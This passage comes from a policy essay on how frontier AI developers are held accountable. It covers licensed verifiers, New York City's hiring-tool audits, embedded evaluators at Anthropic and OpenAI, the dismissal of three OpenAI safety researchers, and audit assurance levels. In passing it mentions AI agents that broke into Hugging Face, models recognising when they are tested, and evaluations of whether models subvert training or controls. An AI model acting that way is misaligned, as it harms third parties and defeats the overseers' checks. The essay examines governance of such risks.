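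Other federal measures come closer to Wallach's first task but apply in other settings. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June national security memorandum calls for AI systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use in the field to "preserve clear lines of accountability". A Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, will coordinate investigations and prosecutions. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) adds that the task force will develop guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures. This guidance could encourage companies to keep better records of who decided what, though prosecutors would normally read them only after a suspected crime.

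By early December, no federal plan required anyone to check who was responsible for a commercial model before its release. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies behind the White House accord set dates for carrying it out, the latest being 31 January 2027. The accord is still a promise by the companies to supervise themselves.

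Congress may go further. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits when developers use AI to build its successors. It would override state laws only where they are less strict. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

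A law with that power could include a check of who is responsible. When a developer hands over a model for testing, the agency could ask for the name of the person who can halt it, interview that person without warning, and time a trial shutdown. This would take only a few hours of the 30 days. Deployers would need a separate check, at least for the most dangerous uses, because the agency would see the model before most deployers had decided how to use it.

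## Private auditors and evaluators

Several proposals would have private organisations, rather than public bodies, examine AI systems. The three main designs are verifiers licensed by a government, audits required by law, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. The company being examined usually chooses the examiner.

### Licensed verifiers

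In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a market in regulation. Governments would require developers to buy oversight from a private regulator, and would license the regulators. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit headed by Andrew Freedman, has since proposed a voluntary version. The policy analyst Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, summarises how it would work:

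1. The government sets safety standards for outcomes and leaves the methods open.
2. It licenses "independent verification organisations".
3. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from one of them, and in return gains partial protection from certain kinds of liability.
4. A verifier can lose its licence if it fails to ensure that the standards are met.

California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, followed much the same plan. The attorney general would have designated the verifiers, and a certified developer would have had a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. A second California bill, AB 1405, would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register helps people identify who examined a system, but it does not show that the auditor was competent.

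The developer would choose and pay its verifier. The verifier's access and freedom to publish would depend on the standards and the contract. It would examine responsibility only if the government included responsibility in the standard, and a standard for outcomes might cover only the model's behaviour. After a bad finding, a developer would lose the certificate and the legal protection, but it could still sell its model because the scheme is voluntary. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator impose penalties, a power that Fathom's version leaves out.

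Freedman supports verifiers because he thinks they separate technical questions from political ones. He says independent organisations working to public standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. This has some appeal in the United States, given the fears of political pressure on the federal testing centre. Scholl doubts that such insulation is possible. He points out that vaccines have become a political issue even though the facts show they are safe.

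Scholl's main objection is that he expects verifiers competing for clients to apply only the minimum rules and sell speed and low prices, because anything else is bad business. Some customers would normally want stricter checks, as a person buying a building wants a strict fire code. But Scholl thinks some AI buyers might prefer a lenient verifier, because they would not bear all the losses from a disaster.

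A hypothetical verifier has four clients, each paying $10 million a year. If it is strict, two clients move to a more lenient rival, and it earns $200 million over ten years. If it is lax, it keeps all four, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a disaster exposes its poor testing and it loses its licence. Its expected income over the same period is about $321 million. Being strict would earn it more only if the yearly chance of losing the licence reached about 17 per cent, or higher once the extra cost of thorough tests is included.

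The example also suggests a partial answer to Scholl. A government could retest a sample of certified models every year, without waiting for a disaster, and withdraw the licence of any verifier that had missed a serious fault. It would need competent testers of its own, but far fewer than if it examined every model.

### What happened to credit ratings

Scholl's leading example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency hesitated to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another. The government had recognised these agencies, much as it would license verifiers, but any penalty was years away and too small to threaten them. If they had refused business, they would have lost market share at once.

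The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it rated AAA in 2006.

The comparison is close on the points that matter most to Scholl: the client chose and paid the rater, rivals were available, and the harm came late. It is less useful for predicting how often verifiers would be wrong, because thousands of ratings failed together when house prices fell across the country, and AI models may not share a weakness of that kind.

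In one respect, verifiers would be harder to discipline than rating agencies. Investors could eventually compare thousands of ratings with what borrowers repaid. But a verifier might certify only five models a year, and if none caused a disaster, nobody would know whether the verifier had been careful or lucky.

Financial penalties on auditors have not always been large either. Scholl notes that an accounting firm that worked for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after the fraud at Enron, but governments have since been reluctant to let another big accounting firm fail, because so few remain. If only three or four organisations could verify advanced models, a regulator would have the same reason to hesitate to let one fail.

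### Audits required by law

Illinois' SB 315 instead makes outside audits a legal duty, so developers cannot opt out. They still have an incentive to choose a lenient auditor, and the law must specify what the audit covers and what consequences its findings have. New York City has several years of experience with these choices.

Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. In practice the employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who needs little more than figures on who applied and who got through. From these the auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

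impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 50 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, and no group has a higher pass rate than white applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The employer must publish a summary with this figure, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the tool. The auditor also does not have to establish who is responsible for the tool, including who chose it and who can overrule it.

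Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had students search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the duty applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

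The city also found few breaches. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

Developers of advanced AI would probably find it harder to evade an audit law than the evidence on evasion suggests. They are few and well known, and whether a training run used more than 10²⁶ operations is harder to dispute than what "substantially assists" means. The evidence applies much better to deployers, who number in the thousands and include bodies like the hypothetical benefits agency. The lack of a pass mark matters for both groups, because an audit law can get reports published without changing anything.

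### Evaluators inside the company

Licensing and audit laws could both end with an examiner testing a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. Many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that no test of a final version could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development.

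In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access". The two companies have since done this quite differently.

Anthropic began with METR, the nonprofit that measures models' time horizons. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

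These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who would see more and could publish without approval.

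OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI told them they would have some of the same internal resources as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needed. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The table shows the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

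| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with systems like those of internal risk teams | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Whether models subvert training or controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch bad behaviour |
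| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

METR is also to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within limits the two agree on. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's recent reported interest in buying Goodfire makes it an awkward choice for an independent check, even if its work is useful.

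Critics have focused on assessors' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can approve the members of some teams and choose which staff they interview. OpenAI told NPR in response that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

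Letting the company approve team members is defensible, since it has to screen outsiders who will see its confidential information. The rule on interviews does more damage. Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

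Apollo can often find evidence besides conversations when the question is about a model, but a conversation may be the only evidence about who is responsible. In the invented example of the benefits agency, the auditor learned from an interview that the senior caseworker had never seen the chart with her name on it. Under Apollo's terms, the agency would have had to confirm that in writing before the public could read it.

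The OpenAI assessors' main subjects do not include who can halt a training run or who is responsible for one. METR's remit at Anthropic is wider, because "practices" can include these questions. Neither company has promised to stop anything if an evaluator finds a serious problem. The consequence the company faces is publicity, which has already had some effect. According to NPR, METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research led to calls for new regulation.

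Both companies chose their own evaluators, and either could decline to renew the arrangement if it disliked a report. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but it could still lose its access. It hopes to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final.

A federal law such as Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act could remove some of this discretion. It proposes audits of AI that helps build its successors, and outside auditors could hardly carry these out without being inside the company.

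### Inspectors at Boeing and in banks

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Both arrangements provide daily access, but a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors, and they can report to a regulator with the power to fine the bank or restrict its business.

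The Boeing 737 MAX is a less reassuring comparison. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. By late 2016, it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft had new software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

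Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 survey of the Boeing staff who did this work. Of those surveyed, 39 per cent said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows that people with formal authority from a regulator may still not feel free to use it against their employer, though it cannot show that pressure caused the crashes.

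This evidence applies most directly to internal auditors and risk teams, who are employed by the company they check, as Boeing's inspectors were. Anthropic does not employ the METR staff who work there, so its managers cannot threaten their careers in the same way. But Boeing's inspectors acted for the FAA, which could ground every MAX and eventually did. If METR found an equally serious problem, it could publish a report but would have to rely on others to act on it.

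### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that he was told verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that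 OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also says that there was a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed people who said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with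 an outside safety organisation.

The two accounts may overlap. A researcher whose job was to help METR could sincerely believe a document fell within that job while his employer believed it did not. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a real breach, used a minor one as an excuse, or did something in between.

The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR, but about six weeks later the company announced new work with METR. OpenAI concedes that the first assessment will be less extensive than the one METR had proposed, and the new terms make informal contact harder. NPR reports that if employees who are not on an approved list approach Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they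 would with colleagues.

An approved list protects the people on it, because they know they may talk, but it does nothing for an engineer who is not on it and has seen something alarming. Private interviews, which METR had asked developers to allow, would help her more. A written statement of what staff may show an evaluator, agreed before the evaluation starts, would also help her more.

If a company still dismisses someone over such contact, it could give the reasons in writing and let an independent body examine the confidential evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board could do this. The researchers addressed their letter to that committee, and it already hears Transluce's disputes over access.

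### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits.

| Level | Evidence | What it supports | Can auditors do it now? |
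|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited tests and mostly the company's own information | Conclusions about a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risk across the company | It is the near-term goal for leading developers |
| 3 | The full range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Greater confidence in the company as a whole | Not yet |
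| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Agreements between countries that do not trust each other | Not yet |

The evidence may include model internals, records of training and computing power, governance documents and interviews, depending on the level. Suppose a developer claims that a duty officer can stop any training run within an hour. At Level 1, an auditor might read the procedure and watch a demonstration. At Level 2, she might interview the officer alone, check records of past halts and order an unannounced halt. At Level 3, she would want to confirm that the procedure covered every cluster and every team. At Level 4, she would have to rule out that the company was hiding a cluster from her, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

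Judging by the published terms, METR's work at Anthropic looks close to Level 2 on this measure. Transluce's pilot looks nearer to Level 1, although it gave access to the raw reasoning of an unreleased model, which is more than most evaluators have seen. A mandatory label would let readers compare them without reading the contracts.

The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. A Level 2 audit could show very convincingly that nobody can stop a system. Companies may be tempted to advertise the level without the conclusion.

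Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations, including how they make safety decisions, which gives their scheme more scope to check who is responsible than a test of a model has. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions they were based on change. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could win business from the scheme, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. A regulator should therefore get other advice before writing the paper's levels into law, though the contributors' affiliations are no reason to dismiss them.

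The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Brundage thinks insurers and large customers could create demand for audits without a law. An insurer that pays for failures has an interest in a strict auditor, which weakens Scholl's objection where harms are insurable. That interest is weaker for the largest disasters, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has.

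### Changing who pays and what follows

If the problem is that companies choose and pay their own assessors, one remedy is to have an independent nonprofit do both. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the nonprofit do this through a common fund, to which each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

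Cost is hardly an obstacle at that scale. AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover a staff of 14, so a single large contribution could support several organisations of its size. It is harder to keep the contributors from controlling the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. But a voluntary member could threaten to leave after a harsh report. Marchant and Wallach faced a similar problem with their committees. A levy set by law would solve this problem because companies could not opt out of it.

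Pooled money does not help much if the company can still pick its assessor. If a fund or regulator assigned the assessor, the company could not shop around. In the invented example above, the strict verifier would no longer lose two clients, so a verifier would earn nothing extra by being lax and would still risk its licence.

Scholl replies that random assignment destroys the competition that was supposed to make verifiers improve. A regulator could make verifiers compete on finding faults by planting known faults in test systems and giving more work to the verifiers that found them. Verifiers might become too specialized in finding planted faults, so the regulator would have to keep inventing new kinds.

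Assessors are also scarce. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations could replace it. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in Britain must. Rotation prevents assessors from growing too close to a company, but a new team needs time to learn a complicated system. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Replacing part of a team at a time would therefore make sense.

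Giving auditors a right to publish would cost less than any of these measures. Anthropic's terms with METR show that a company can grant this right and still protect its secrets. The right should cover models that only the company uses, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not available to customers. Transluce cannot publish results about such models. The OpenAI board's committee will see Transluce's complete report, but Hugging Face would not see it in a similar case.

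Publishing some findings would also help attackers, so a short delay for repairs is reasonable. The delay should have a fixed end and should not prevent the evaluator from warning a victim.

Even after a finding is published, the company is still free to do nothing about it, as New York employers are when an audit shows a poor impact ratio. A duty to correct would set a deadline for fixing each serious fault and require the evaluator to repeat the test the system failed. But evaluators may hesitate to report a finding that they know will halt a launch, and companies will press them harder not to. It would therefore be better for evaluators to report the facts and for a regulator to decide which faults must be fixed before release. If the regulator leaves the choice to the company, a named executive could sign the decision not to fix the fault, and the evaluator could publish the executive's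 name with the finding.
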